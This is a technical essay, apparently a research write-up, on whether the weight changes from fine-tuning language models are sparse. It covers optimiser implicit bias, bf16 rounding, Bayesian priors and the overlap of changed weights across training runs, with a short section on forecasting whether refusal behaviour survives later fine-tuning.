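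Developers usually train language models with Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's gradient by a running measure of its recent size. This makes all the changes equally large on the first step, however much the gradients differ. In this example the two gradients then shrink in proportion, so the later steps are equal too, and the result is (1/3, 1/3). The largest entry in this solution is smaller than in any other exact solution. Equal steps therefore spread the change as evenly as possible, which is the opposite of what a sparse-deviation prior assumes.

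| Method | δ | Length | Sum of absolute changes | Effect on input (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (0.4, 0.2) | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Absolute-value penalty | (0.5, 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Equal steps | (0.33, 0.33) | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

The last column shows what happens to an input that wasn't in the training data. If (0, 1) stood for a harmful request, the sparse solution would leave the model's response unchanged, and the equal-steps solution would change it most. All three solutions fit the training data equally well, so the difference comes entirely from the method. A language model has billions of weights and often only a few thousand fine-tuning examples, which leaves far more room for such differences.

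### Early stopping resembles a squared penalty

Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't explicitly penalize deviation from the pretrained weights, but it starts from them and usually stops before they have moved as far as they could. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018) call this an implicit bias toward the initial solution in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*.

*A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) works out how strong the bias is for linear regression when gradient descent starts with all coefficients at zero. To apply the result to fine-tuning, we can treat the coefficients as δ and the outcomes as the source model's errors.

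The comparison goes direction by direction. Let s be the mean square of the inputs along one direction. A squared penalty of strength λ keeps a share s/(s + λ) of the change that unpenalised least squares would make in that direction. Gradient descent with very small steps, stopped at time t, keeps 1 − e^(−ts). Setting λ = 1/t makes the two similar:

| ts | Kept under the squared penalty | Kept under early stopping |
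|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 10% |
| 1 | 50% | 63% |
| 10 | 91% | over 99.9% |

Ali and colleagues proved that, for any inputs, the expected squared error of early stopping is at most 1.69 times that of the matching squared penalty. When the stopping time and λ are both chosen optimally, and the errors are averaged over true coefficients with no preferred direction, the ratio is at most 1.22.

In the two-weight example, s is 5 along (2, 1) and zero perpendicular to it. Stopping at t = 0.2 gives δ = (0.25, 0.13), and the matching penalty gives δ = (0.20, 0.10). Both deviations point in the same direction, and neither has a zero entry.

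For least squares, then, early-stopped fine-tuning behaves much like the norm-bounded estimator. But Ali and colleagues also derived the exact penalty that early stopping minimises. It is a quadratic penalty that, unlike the plain squared length, penalises changes more heavily in directions where the inputs vary little, so its matrix P depends on the target inputs. A statistician could calculate P from the customer's inputs without seeing the desired answers, but would need those inputs first.

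It's uncertain how far this carries over to language models. Their outputs aren't linear in the weights, their training loss isn't squared error, and Adam takes a different path from gradient descent even when there are only two weights.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned image classifiers with L2-SP, an explicit penalty on the squared deviation from the source weights. It raised accuracy from 79.6% to 84.2% on indoor scenes and from 81.4% to 85.1% on dog breeds, even though training already stopped early. The implicit pull toward the source was evidently too weak for these tasks. But part of the gain may exist only because the comparison runs used ordinary weight decay, which pulls the weights toward zero and so away from the source.

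The absolute-value version, L1-SP, did worse than L2-SP, and in one setting worse than ordinary weight decay. Li and colleagues attribute this to optimisation problems. The gradient of an absolute-value penalty jumps at zero deviation, where fine-tuning begins, and training remained somewhat unstable even after they smoothed out the jump. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether L1-SP did worse because the sparse-deviation assumption is wrong or because the penalty was hard to optimise.

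### When fine-tuning favours sparsity

Gradient descent can also produce sparse solutions when a model has more than one layer. In *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning*, Lippl and Lindsey (2023) studied a simple network in which each input feature's coefficient is the product of two weights, one per layer. They pretrained it on one task, reset the second-layer weights to a small value, and fine-tuned it on another task until it fitted the data exactly.

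Fine-tuning finds the exact solution that minimises a penalty, which depends on how heavily pretraining used each feature. Let a be a feature's coefficient after pretraining and β its coefficient after fine-tuning. If a is large compared with β, the penalty is close to β²/|a|. If a is close to zero, the penalty is roughly proportional to |β|. Raising β from 1 to 2 multiplies the penalty by 4 when a is 100, but by about 2.2 when a is 0.001. Fine-tuning therefore reuses strong pretrained features readily and adds few new ones. Between these two extremes, the network relies on a sparse subset of its pretrained features, a regime that Lippl and Lindsey call nested feature selection.

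This penalty isn't exchangeable, because it treats features differently according to what happened in pretraining, so it could help forecast which ones the new task will use. However, it favours sparse coefficients rather than sparse deviations. Because of the reset, the penalty is lowest when β is zero, not when β equals a. If pretraining used 40 features and the new task needs only 10 of them, fine-tuning sets the other 30 coefficients to zero. The new coefficients are sparser, but at least 30 have changed.

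Lippl and Lindsey also analysed a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, this time minimising the squared length of the weight changes directly. The resulting penalty on the features was often closer to an absolute value than to a square, particularly when a feature changed direction during fine-tuning. So limiting the norm of the weight changes can produce a sparse choice of features, and the change in what the network computes could be concentrated even if all the weights moved slightly.

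The link to chat models is indirect. Fine-tuning a chat model normally keeps the output layer, whereas the theory assumes it is reset. The deep networks tested were image classifiers, and feature selection in them was inferred from the number of dimensions their activations occupied.

### "Few weights changed" depends on the coordinates

Counting changed weights assumes that individual weights are the right units. But rescaling a ReLU neuron can change how sparse a later deviation looks without changing any predictions.

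A single ReLU neuron with positive incoming weight w and outgoing weight v outputs wvx for a positive input x. Model A has w = 1 and v = 1, and model B has w = 10 and v = 0.1. The product wv is the same in both, so they give identical outputs for every input. If we train both by gradient descent with very small steps until the output doubles, both weights in model A rise by 0.41. In model B, v rises by 0.10 and w by only 0.0015, because the gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight.

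The two models behaved identically to each other both before and after training, but training changed both weights of model A and practically only one weight of model B. With equal-sized steps, as in Adam, both weights of model B would rise by about 0.10, and the apparent sparsity would vanish.

The choice of coordinates matters for whole matrices too. A singular value decomposition writes a matrix as a sum of terms, each a column multiplied by a row and scaled by a number called a singular value. *Weight Spectra Induced Efficient Model Adaptation* (2025) found that fine-tuning LLaMA3-8B on commonsense questions mainly enlarged the top singular values of the matrices examined and left the rest largely unchanged. Such a change is concentrated in a few singular values but spread across many weights. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, raising one singular value by 1 changes all 16.8 million entries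 by about 0.0002 each, if the entries within the column and within the row are equal in size.

The count of changed weights is still meaningful. The optimiser works in the particular coordinates the model was released in, so the changes could really be sparse in those coordinates. But that sparsity would depend partly on the optimiser and the choice of coordinates, and it might disappear if someone rotated the model's internal coordinates before fine-tuning.

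### What the sparse view implies for safety

If deviations are sparse, we can estimate how many of the weights behind refusal later training would leave unchanged. Suppose a model has eight billion weights, refusal depends on 3% of them (240 million), and later training changes 20% of all weights, chosen independently of the refusal weights. Training would then change about 48 million of the refusal weights and leave about 192 million, or 80%, unchanged. Chance would shift these counts by only about 6,000.

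Under an exchangeable prior, an expected 80% of any set of weights fixed in advance stays unchanged, whatever the set's size and whether it serves refusal or French grammar. The forecast therefore adds nothing about safety beyond the assumption that which weights change is independent of which weights serve safety, and that assumption could easily fail. Safety tuning and later fine-tuning use similar optimisers on similar text, so the weights that moved most the first time may be likely to move again. If safety weights were twice as likely to change as the average weight, an expected 60% would stay unchanged. Since safety weights make up only 3% of the model and fine-tuning changes 20%, it could also change all of them or none.

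Predicting how many refusals survive also requires a separate theory of how refusal depends on the weights. If 80% of the safety weights survive and a refusal needs ten particular ones intact, its chance of surviving is 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. If any one of the ten is enough, the refusal will almost certainly survive.

If training moves every weight a little, it changes every safety weight, and the overlap calculation gives no forecast. Counting only changes above some threshold would give one, but it would depend on the threshold. A norm-bounded prior implies only that the safety weights should receive about 3% of the squared length of the deviation. How much this weakens refusal depends on the Fisher information, which this prior leaves out.

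### How to score a forecast

A fair test would fit the prior on some fine-tuning runs and score it on others that used different datasets. The number of runs matters more than the number of weights, because all eight billion weight changes in one run share the same data, optimiser and learning rate. They are therefore much closer to one observation than to eight billion.

One suitable score is the likelihood, the probability that the fitted prior assigns to the weight changes in the held-out runs. It shows whether a horseshoe, a Laplace or a Gaussian distribution best matches the sizes of the changes. As Bhadra and colleagues note, the horseshoe's density is unbounded at zero, so a single weight that didn't change would give it an infinite score. Comparing the probabilities of small intervals, such as the gaps between neighbouring numbers the computer can store, avoids this problem.

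Randomly shuffling the weight changes in a held-out run doesn't change their likelihood under an exchangeable prior, so a high likelihood wouldn't show that the prior predicts which weights change. Testing that requires ranking the weights from most to least likely to change. A standard measure is the probability that a randomly chosen weight that changed ranks above a randomly chosen one that didn't. It is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0.5 for guessing, and an exchangeable prior can't do better than guessing.

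The ranking should also beat simple alternatives, such as ordering the weights by their size in the source model, by their layer's average movement, or by their gradients on a small sample of the customer's data. It should also beat copying the weight changes from an earlier run, which will do well without any Bayesian statistics if the same weights move whatever the dataset.

The safety claim needs a separate score, the gap between predicted and actual attack success rates on held-out runs. Simple alternatives to compare against include the average rate in earlier runs and the total length of the deviation. No forecast made before training can be perfect, since harmful compliance in Cao and colleagues' runs varied even when only the random seed changed.

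### The closest existing test

No published study appears to have fitted either of Abba and colleagues' priors to the weight changes of language models and tested the resulting predictions on new fine-tuning runs. The closest is *BayesTune* (Kim and Hospedales, 2023), which uses a sparse-deviation prior to decide which weights to train. It gives each of the roughly 125 million weights in the language model RoBERTa-base a Laplace prior centred on its pretrained value.

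Every weight has its own scale, but all the scales share a prior distribution that favours very small values. The prior is therefore exchangeable, and the differences between weights come from the target data. The method first runs a noisy form of gradient descent on those data, adjusting weights and scales together. It then selects the 0.5% of weights with the largest average scales, freezes the others at their pretrained values and trains again.

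The table shows average scores on seven language tasks, with ten runs per task. All the selective methods trained 0.5% of the weights. Kim and Hospedales took the figures for the competing methods from an earlier paper.

| Weights trained | Average score |
|---|---|
| All | 74.8 |
| 0.5%, chosen at random | 74.6 |
| 0.5%, largest weights | 73.9 |
| 0.5%, largest gradients | 77.1 |
| 0.5%, BayesTune | 78.1 |

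The prior, combined with target data, evidently helps find weights that are worth training. But the gain over choosing by gradient is only one point, and the scores measure accuracy on the task. Kim and Hospedales didn't check whether ordinary fine-tuning, which can change every weight, would have changed the ones BayesTune selected. Their final deviation is sparse because the method freezes 99.5% of the weights. On a vision transformer, using the approach to select among the original weights did significantly worse than training small added modules.

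The most direct evidence on the location claim is that training a random 0.5% of the weights worked about as well as training all of them. Very different sets of weight changes can therefore work about equally well for the same task. As in the two-weight example, knowing the task isn't enough to determine which weights will change.

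## Are the weight changes in fine-tuned language models sparse?

A sparse-deviation prior implies that most weights should still have their starting values after fine-tuning. Developers of open models often publish a model before and after a stage of training, so anyone can check this by comparing the two versions weight by weight.

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared weights before and after training for ten models and seven training algorithms, counting DPO as reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged, which they summarize as changing only 5–30% of a model. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86% of the weights were unchanged after 8,000 training steps. SFT left only 6–15% unchanged. Nothing in the training was designed to produce sparsity. In one of their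 own experiments, a penalty for drifting from the reference model made little difference (69.8% unchanged with the penalty, 68.8% without).

Most of the unchanged weights are a by-product of the number format, and SFT produces just as many of them under the same conditions. The results above therefore don't establish that a sparse-deviation prior fits reinforcement learning well and SFT badly, even though they appear to.

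### What counts as unchanged

Mukherjee and colleagues treated two values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001, a tolerance that is too loose for small weights. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that a weight can double from 0.000001 to 0.000002 and still count as unchanged. In an appendix to the earlier paper, a tolerance a thousand times smaller cut the unchanged share from 81% to 52% for one model and from 96% to 72% for another, though it made little difference for some. Under this stricter test, fine-tuning had changed 12–50% of the weights in the 12 models listed.

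Zhu and colleagues count a weight as unchanged only if both files store exactly the same value. By this measure, reinforcement learning left 36–92% of the weights unchanged in the models they examined, and SFT left 0.6–18.8%. *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) again uses the fixed tolerance. Two of the reinforcement learning models appear in both papers. DeepScaleR-1.5B has 77% of its weights unchanged under the fixed tolerance and 54% under the exact test, while DeepCoder-1.5B has 70% and 45.5%.

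The gap between SFT and reinforcement learning remains under the exact test, but there are exceptions. When Mukherjee and colleagues ran SFT on correct answers the model had written itself, 91% of the weights stayed the same. Wu and colleagues list two SFT models with 22% and 60% of weights unchanged. On the reinforcement learning side, Mukherjee and colleagues report a DPO model, Zephyr-7B, with only 7.7% unchanged. They conclude that the algorithm matters less than whether the training text resembles what the model would have written.

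The Zephyr figure is doubtful, though. *What a Weight Update Buys* finds that 26% of Zephyr's weights are exactly the same as in its SFT predecessor, and a looser test on the same two models would find at least as many unchanged weights. The two papers may have compared Zephyr with different starting models.

### How rounding turns small changes into zeros

Most of these models store their weights in bf16, a 16-bit format that keeps eight significant binary digits. The gap between neighbouring bf16 numbers grows with their size. It is between 1/256 and 1/128 of the number itself, so near 0.02 it is about 0.00012. The 32-bit format fp32 keeps 24 significant binary digits, and its gap near 0.02 is about two billionths.

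When a computer adds an update to a bf16 weight, it rounds the result to the nearest number bf16 can store, so an update smaller than half the gap between neighboring numbers leaves the weight unchanged. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (Singh, 2026) works out the consequences for models that control robots. Rounding erases every update smaller than 1/512 of the weight, and some up to twice that size. An update of 0.00001 therefore cannot change any weight larger than about 0.004. In one of the robot models, 88% of the weights in the main trainable part were above that size. Updates this small are common in fine-tuning, because Adam typically moves each weight by at most the learning rate at every step, and the learning rate is often 0.00001 or lower.

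These losses don't average out over a run. Suppose a weight of 0.02 receives 1,000 updates of 0.00001, all in the same direction. Without rounding, it would end at 0.03, but in bf16 it never changes, because rounding erases each update before the next one is applied.

The standard fix is to keep a second copy of the weights in fp32, add the updates to that copy, and round only the weights used for computation. After about six updates of 0.00001, the total passes half the gap between neighboring bf16 values, and the bf16 weight changes too. The extra copy takes memory, and some training software leaves it out.

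### Rounding during training and rounding at storage

Rounding can therefore produce zeros either during training or when the model is saved. Without an fp32 copy, a weight may stay frozen throughout training while the others adjust around it. The trained model then differs from its source in only some of its weights, though the cause is the number format. With an fp32 copy, practically every weight changes during training, and rounding creates the zeros only when the developer saves the result in bf16.

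*What a Weight Update Buys* tests the first case by training Qwen2.5-0.5B with and without an fp32 copy. Each run took 600 steps on the same answers, at one of three learning rates. The displacement in the table is the length of the weight change divided by the length of the original weights.

| Learning rate | Method | Displacement with fp32 copy | Unchanged with fp32 copy | Unchanged without it |
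|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | SFT | 0.0013 | under 0.5% | 99% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | DPO | 0.0003 | under 0.5% | 99% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | SFT | 0.0060 | under 0.5% | 90% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | DPO | 0.0029 | under 0.5% | 91% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | SFT | 0.037 | under 0.5% | 36% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | DPO | 0.030 | under 0.5% | 37% |

With the fp32 copy, almost every weight changed under both SFT and DPO. A short reinforcement learning run on maths problems, also with an fp32 copy, gave the same result. Without the copy, SFT and DPO left almost the same share of weights unchanged at each learning rate. This undermines the contrast between dense changes from SFT and sparse changes from reinforcement learning, because the comparisons of public models didn't match learning rates. Learning rates can be very low, such as the 5 × 10⁻⁷ that Mukherjee and colleagues used in their own DPO experiments and the 10⁻⁶ that Zhu and colleagues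 used for reinforcement learning.

Altaf (2026) ran into the same problem in the first experiments for *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, which stored the weights in bf16 during training. Between 77% and 98% of the weights never changed. After Altaf switched to fp32, at most about one weight in 100,000 stayed the same. Some weights really don't change, however. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, about 4.5% stayed the same even with an fp32 copy, because they belong to vocabulary entries that the model doesn't use.

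*What a Weight Update Buys* tests the effect of rounding at storage by repeating the DPO stage of OLMo-2-1B, whose developers released the model before and after DPO, along with the data and settings. Two reruns from the same starting point each took 2,955 steps and kept an fp32 copy of the weights. Both moved the weights almost exactly as far as the original run had. When the author rounded the results to bf16, 47.8% and 47.9% of the weights were identical to the starting model's, compared with 47.9% in the released model.

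Saving the file must have produced most of those zeros, since runs with an fp32 copy change nearly every weight. Altaf counted 39% zeros for the same model after leaving out the token embeddings and the output layer, so the embeddings probably contain a disproportionate share of the zeros.

Most of the weight changes that survive storage are barely large enough for bf16 to record. In the released Tülu-3-8B DPO model, 76% of the weights are unchanged, and another 16% moved by exactly one step, the smallest change the format can represent. These one-step changes account for 73% of the squared length of the stored deviation. If DPO had made large changes to a select group of weights and left the rest unchanged, few of the stored changes would be this small.

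### Do the frozen weights matter?

Mukherjee and colleagues ran an experiment that seems to show real sparsity. They took the weights that had changed by the end of a training run, froze all the others, and trained again from the start on the same data. With DPO, this restricted training gave an average score of 41.9 on five reasoning tests, compared with 40.3 when every weight could change. With PRIME, a reinforcement learning method, it gave 72.2% accuracy on maths problems, compared with 69.8%.

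They also report that the restricted DPO run ended with 94% of its weights equal to those of the full run. By the same test, 81% of the released Tülu-3-8B DPO model's weights equal those of the model it started from, so the 94% match is less striking than it sounds. The match rises to 100% with a tolerance of 0.0001, but a typical change in the Tülu DPO stage is far smaller, about 0.00002 for a weight of 0.02.

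The accuracy results are more informative because they show that a model can learn these tasks without changing the frozen weights. But BayesTune's comparison gave a similar result for training a random 0.5% of the weights, even though the unrestricted model could change the rest. The accuracy results therefore don't show that unrestricted training would leave the frozen weights unchanged.

Mukherjee and colleagues go further for PRIME and say that about 70% of the weights stay untouched throughout training. They looked at bf16 checkpoints from 21 points in the run, and in bf16 an update lost to rounding looks the same as no update.

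Losing updates can also hurt performance. Singh trained a robot-control model called π0.5 at its default learning rate, storing most of its weights in bf16. It completed 89.0% of its test tasks, compared with 97.7% when training used an fp32 copy of the weights. At a tenth of that learning rate, it completed 5.1%, compared with 80.9% with the fp32 copy, although these runs were too short for even the fp32 version to finish learning. Robot-control models do a different job from chat models, but their weight updates use the same arithmetic. bf16 freezes weights because of their size, and changing some of them would have helped.

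### How far each stage moves the weights

If rounding creates the zeros, their number should depend on how large the changes were. The size of the changes differs enormously between released models. The table combines the measurements in *What a Weight Update Buys* for Olmo-3-7B, Tülu-3-8B, Zephyr-7B and OLMo-2-1B.

| Training stage | Relative displacement | Weights exactly unchanged |
|---|---|---|
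| Long stretches of pretraining | 0.37–0.38 | under 0.5% |
| SFT | 0.15–0.16 | 1% |
| DPO | 0.0004–0.0014 | 26–79% |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | 0.0005–0.0015 | 53–79% |

Both SFT stages are from Olmo-3-7B. Altaf measured 0.098 for SFT on OLMo-2-1B, and between 0.01 and 0.13 for all of post-training in seven pairs of base and chat models. So 0.15 is typical of a large SFT stage, and a customer's short run could give a much smaller value.

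A displacement of 0.001 means the typical change is a thousandth of a typical weight. Rounding to bf16 erases any change smaller than about two to four thousandths of the weight. Most changes in a DPO stage therefore fall below this limit, while most in a large SFT stage are far above it.

Even if the change isn't sparse at all, rounding to bf16 produces some zeros. To estimate how many, suppose the weights follow a bell curve around zero and each one changes by a random amount drawn from a second, narrower bell curve. With a displacement of 0.15, rounding returns about 1% of the weights to their starting values, which matches the SFT stages in the table. With 0.00085, it returns about 81%. The Tülu-3 DPO stage moved almost exactly that far, and 76% of its weights were unchanged.

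All 14 of the DPO and reinforcement learning stages measured have fewer zeros than this calculation gives for their displacement. For Zephyr, it gives 70%, but the measured figure is 26%. Only a rough match is possible, because some matrices have much larger entries than others and so real weights don't follow a single bell curve. Still, a dense change would be enough to account for all the zeros in these models.

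Zhu and colleagues agree that the sparsity is superficial, but they don't think precision alone explains it. When they raised the learning rate in a reinforcement learning run so that more updates would be large enough to survive rounding, the sparsity largely disappeared, though they give no figures. They also note that Shenfeld and colleagues saw most of it vanish after storing the weights in fp32. But they argue against a purely numerical explanation because their training software keeps the optimiser's running averages and the summed gradients in fp32. They think the unchanged weights also require a consistent bias in reinforcement learning, which concentrates the visible changes in particular parts of the model.

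Higher precision inside the optimiser keeps some weight changes from being lost to rounding during training, but it doesn't affect the rounding when the model is saved. The OLMo-2 reruns show that this final rounding alone can leave nearly half the weights unchanged. Zhu and colleagues are right that rounding can't be the full explanation. It erases only small changes, and SFT models in the same format have few unchanged weights, so something else must keep the changes in reinforcement learning small.

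The learning rate explains much of that. In the controlled Qwen2.5-0.5B runs, raising it a hundredfold made the DPO displacement about 90 times larger, while switching from DPO to SFT at a fixed learning rate made it only 1.2 to 4 times larger. Training length also seems to matter. Two models in Zhu and colleagues' list came from an unusually long project, with over 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and had 36% and 38% of their weights unchanged. Three others from the same starting model had 45–54% unchanged. The stronger evidence for a bias concerns which weights change rather than how many.

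### The shape of the changes

A deviation with no zeros could still be close to sparse if a few weights changed a lot and the rest barely changed. The horseshoe prior describes this pattern. Ruling it out requires the distribution of the changes before rounding.

Du, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Location-Aware Cosine Adaptation for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on 52,000 general instructions and found that the weight changes within each matrix closely followed a normal distribution. They measured the total variation distance between the changes and a fitted normal distribution, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of values. Their null hypothesis was that this distance is below 0.001, and they could not reject it for any matrix they tested.

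Failing to reject this hypothesis doesn't prove it, but if it is true, any heavy tails must be slight. A few very large changes would widen the fitted curve and pull it away from the bulk of the data. Even if these changes made up 1% of the squared length, the distance between the curve and the data would be about 0.0024.

Du and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument for the bell curve, but it is weaker evidence because the conclusion is partly built into the assumptions. Their proof assumes that the ideal weights for a new task differ from the pretrained ideal by independent Gaussian amounts with equal variance, which is the norm-bounded prior with a fixed width.

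*Unveiling the Mystery of Weight in Large Foundation Models* (Si, Jiang and Shen, 2025) also reports bell-shaped changes in LLaMA-7B, this time after training on commonsense questions. The training used two variants of LoRA, which build each weight's change from a sum of products, one for each unit of rank. Sums of many random terms tend toward a bell curve, so the shape may come from the method as much as from the task.

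Si and colleagues' statistical check can't detect heavy tails because it discards every value more than three standard deviations from the mean. It then calculates kurtosis, a measure of how much of a distribution lies in its tails. They compare the results with 3, the kurtosis of a full normal distribution, but a normal distribution trimmed this way has a kurtosis of only 2.83. The pretrained weights of LLaMA-7B have a kurtosis of 3.02, which they read as Gaussian but which suggests slightly heavier tails.

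Neither study found heavy tails within a matrix, and only the first could have detected them. Each used one model, and neither examined DPO or reinforcement learning. A more direct test would be to measure the share of the total squared change that comes from the largest 1% of unrounded changes. This share is about 8% for a normal distribution and about 16% for a Laplace distribution. It would be much higher if a few entries dominated.

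Pooling matrices can also produce heavy tails. Si and colleagues found that the changes are larger in deeper layers. If the changes in half of a model's matrices were three times as large as those in the other half, the combined changes would have a kurtosis of about 4.9, even if each matrix followed a perfect bell curve. A horseshoe might then seem to fit a histogram of the whole model, when a separate bell curve for each matrix would fit better.

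Weight changes can have a bell-shaped histogram without being random noise. Si and colleagues come close to claiming that they are noise, because adding random matrices to a small language model and training only their scale raised its average score on a set of language tasks from 71.7 to 78.6. Full fine-tuning, however, raised it to 88.2. When Altaf added a Gaussian change to Qwen3-0.6B that was as large as its real post-training change, accuracy on maths problems fell from 59.5% to under 5%.

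The changes differ from noise in how they are arranged. In Altaf's SFT run on Qwen2.5-0.5B, the strongest direction in a matrix accounted for 4.2% of the change's squared length on average, compared with 0.6% for noise. Most of the rest was spread over a long tail of weaker directions. A histogram can't show this structure because it doesn't depend on the order of the entries, and a prior that treats every weight independently can't represent it either.

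### Which prior fits which kind of training

For SFT with an fp32 copy of the weights, the norm-bounded prior is clearly better than the sparse one. Almost every weight changes, and in the best available test the changes within each matrix follow a bell curve. For a large SFT stage, the prior's width should be about 0.10 to 0.16 of the typical weight size. Giving each matrix its own width would probably improve the fit, since the changes are larger in deeper layers.

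DPO and reinforcement learning with an fp32 copy also change almost every weight, so a prior with exact zeros is wrong for them too. A norm-bounded prior about a hundred times narrower matches the total distance. Its match to the shape is less certain, because the tests for a bell curve all used SFT or LoRA. A horseshoe prior, which has no exact zeros, could still describe these updates if fp32 measurements showed that a few changes dominate.

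A sparse prior describes what happened during training only when there was no fp32 copy of the weights. In that case, most weights never move at low learning rates. A spike-and-slab prior suits this better than a horseshoe because it allows exact zeros. But the prior shouldn't treat the weights as exchangeable, because the frozen ones are mainly the large ones, and the learning rate sets the size cut-off.

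Fitting priors directly to a released model's stored bf16 values could easily favor the wrong one. A spike-and-slab prior would beat a bell curve by a wide margin, because a continuous distribution gives no probability to a change of exactly zero. Scoring each prior on the range of changes that round to the same stored value fixes this. For a weight of 0.02 and a typical DPO change of 0.000017, a bell curve puts more than 99.9% of its probability on changes that round back to the starting value, so it predicts the zero without assuming sparsity.

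The same caution applies to forecasts that count how many refusal weights survive. For OLMo-2-1B, the earlier overlap calculation would estimate that 48% of these weights survived the DPO stage if the developers saved the model in bf16, and almost none if they saved it in fp32, even though the two files would contain practically the same model.

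## Can anything known beforehand tell which weights will move?

When training keeps an fp32 copy of the weights, practically every weight changes, so predicting where changes occur means predicting either which weights will move furthest or which will differ in the released file. Most published evidence concerns the released file, where rounding to bf16 hides many of the changes.

### Do different runs change the same weights?

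If the starting model determined which weights move, runs on different data would change the same ones. Zhu and colleagues checked this with five public models trained from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on different datasets. For each pair of runs, they calculated the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of weights that both runs changed divided by the number that at least one of them changed.

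Suppose a matrix has ten weights and two runs each change six of them, with four in common. Together, the runs change eight different weights, so the overlap is 4/8 = 0.5. Two unrelated runs that each change six weights would share 3.6 on average, for an overlap of about 0.43.

In the seven weight matrices of the model's 13th block, the overlap was 0.55–0.60, compared with 0.37–0.47 expected by chance. The changes also formed stripes, which are whole rows or columns that changed in most runs. A similar pattern appeared early in a separate training run and persisted.

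This advantage over chance is modest. In the matrix that computes attention queries, the overlap was 0.58, compared with 0.43 expected by chance. If all five runs changed equally many weights, each changed about 60% of this matrix. Under that assumption, a weight that changed in one run had a 73% chance of changing in another, compared with 40% for a weight that didn't change. Using one run's changes to predict another's would score about 0.67 on the ranking measure described earlier, where guessing scores 0.5.

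In *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) found larger ratios, between 2.3 and 3.1 times chance. They studied on-policy distillation, in which a model writes its own answers and a teacher model gives feedback on every token. Their runs visibly changed fewer weights, which makes higher ratios possible.

Rounding alone could produce most of this overlap. Suppose two runs change every weight by independent random amounts. After rounding to bf16, the changes that remain in each file are mainly in the small weights, so the two sets of changed weights overlap.

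The last column below gives the estimated size of this effect if weights and changes both follow bell curves and each run's changes are just large enough to alter the observed share of weights. Each figure is the chance that a weight changed by one run was also changed by the other.

| Runs compared | Unrelated runs | Observed | Rounding alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, five runs (Zhu and colleagues) | 60% | 73% | 71% |
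| Two random seeds (Mukherjee and colleagues) | 37% | 61% | 63% |
| Reinforcement learning and distillation (Yu and colleagues) | 17% | 52% | 52% |
| The same pair in a vision-language model (Yu and colleagues) | 33% | 75% | 84% |
| Distillation from two teachers (Yu and colleagues) | 30% | 79% | 76% |
| Distillation on two datasets (Yu and colleagues) | 30% | 72% | 61% |

Only the last comparison shows clearly more overlap than rounding would produce. The calculation is rough and doesn't rule out that fine-tuning tends to change certain weights, but it means that above-chance overlap in bf16 files is weak evidence of such a tendency.

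Altaf compared the 16 strongest directions of the change in each weight matrix. For SmolLM2, a small language model, these directions overlapped by 0.34–0.51 between runs with different random seeds, but by only 0.12–0.13 between runs on different datasets. Across unrelated datasets, the cosine similarity of the changes themselves was between 0.001 and 0.006, where zero means no correlation. Altaf concludes that fine-tuning uses some directions whatever the data, but that the updates themselves differ. Knowing that one run raised a weight therefore barely helps predict whether a run on other data will raise or lower it.

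### Principal directions and rotated models

Zhu and colleagues attribute the overlap to the geometry of the starting model. Reinforcement learning limits how far the model's outputs can shift at each step. Within that limit, weights can move furthest in directions that barely affect the outputs, and pretraining determines those directions.

Measuring this sensitivity directly takes a lot of computation for models that write long answers, so they use principal weights as a stand-in. They find these weights by taking the singular value decomposition of a weight matrix and rebuilding the matrix from only the terms with the largest singular values. The principal weights are those with the largest entries in the rebuilt matrix. Reinforcement learning changed principal weights less often than expected by chance, and small weights more often.

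Yu and colleagues give figures for both patterns. They labeled 10% of each matrix's weights as principal and the smallest 10% as small, so if changes were unrelated to these labels, 10% of them would fall in each group. The last column uses the same bell-curve calculation as before.

| Training | Weights changed | Changes in principal weights | Changes in small weights | Small weights, rounding alone |
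|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation on fixed answers | 97% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| SFT | 73% | 9% | 12% | 13% |
| Reinforcement learning (JustRL) | 65% | 8% | 14% | 15% |
| Reinforcement learning (DeepScaleR) | 22% | 5% | 30% | 39% |
| On-policy distillation | 17% | 5% | 37% | 48% |

Both patterns grow stronger as fewer weights visibly change. The JustRL model was trained with reinforcement learning but moved unusually far, and its figures look like those for SFT. Here SFT changes principal weights slightly less often than chance, although Zhu and colleagues say that it targets them. The last two rows show a weaker preference for small weights than rounding alone would produce, perhaps partly because Yu and colleagues ignored changes below 0.00001, which are more likely to be visible in very small weights.

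Rounding could also explain why principal weights seem to resist change, if they tend to be large. In Zhu and colleagues' data, many of the principal weights that changed were small, and leaving those out further lowered the overlap between principal weights and changed weights.

In their most direct test, they changed the starting model's weights but not its outputs. In an attention layer, one matrix turns the input into a list of values, and another turns a weighted average of those values into the layer's output. Rotating the values and adjusting the second matrix to match leaves the output the same. Suppose weights of 0.1 and 0 turn an input into two values, and weights of 5 and 2 combine those values into the output. The input's total effect on the output is 0.1 × 5 + 0 × 2 = 0.5. A rotation could change the first pair of weights to 0.08 and 0.06 and the second to 2.8 and 4.6, and the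 effect would still be 0.08 × 2.8 + 0.06 × 4.6 = 0.5.

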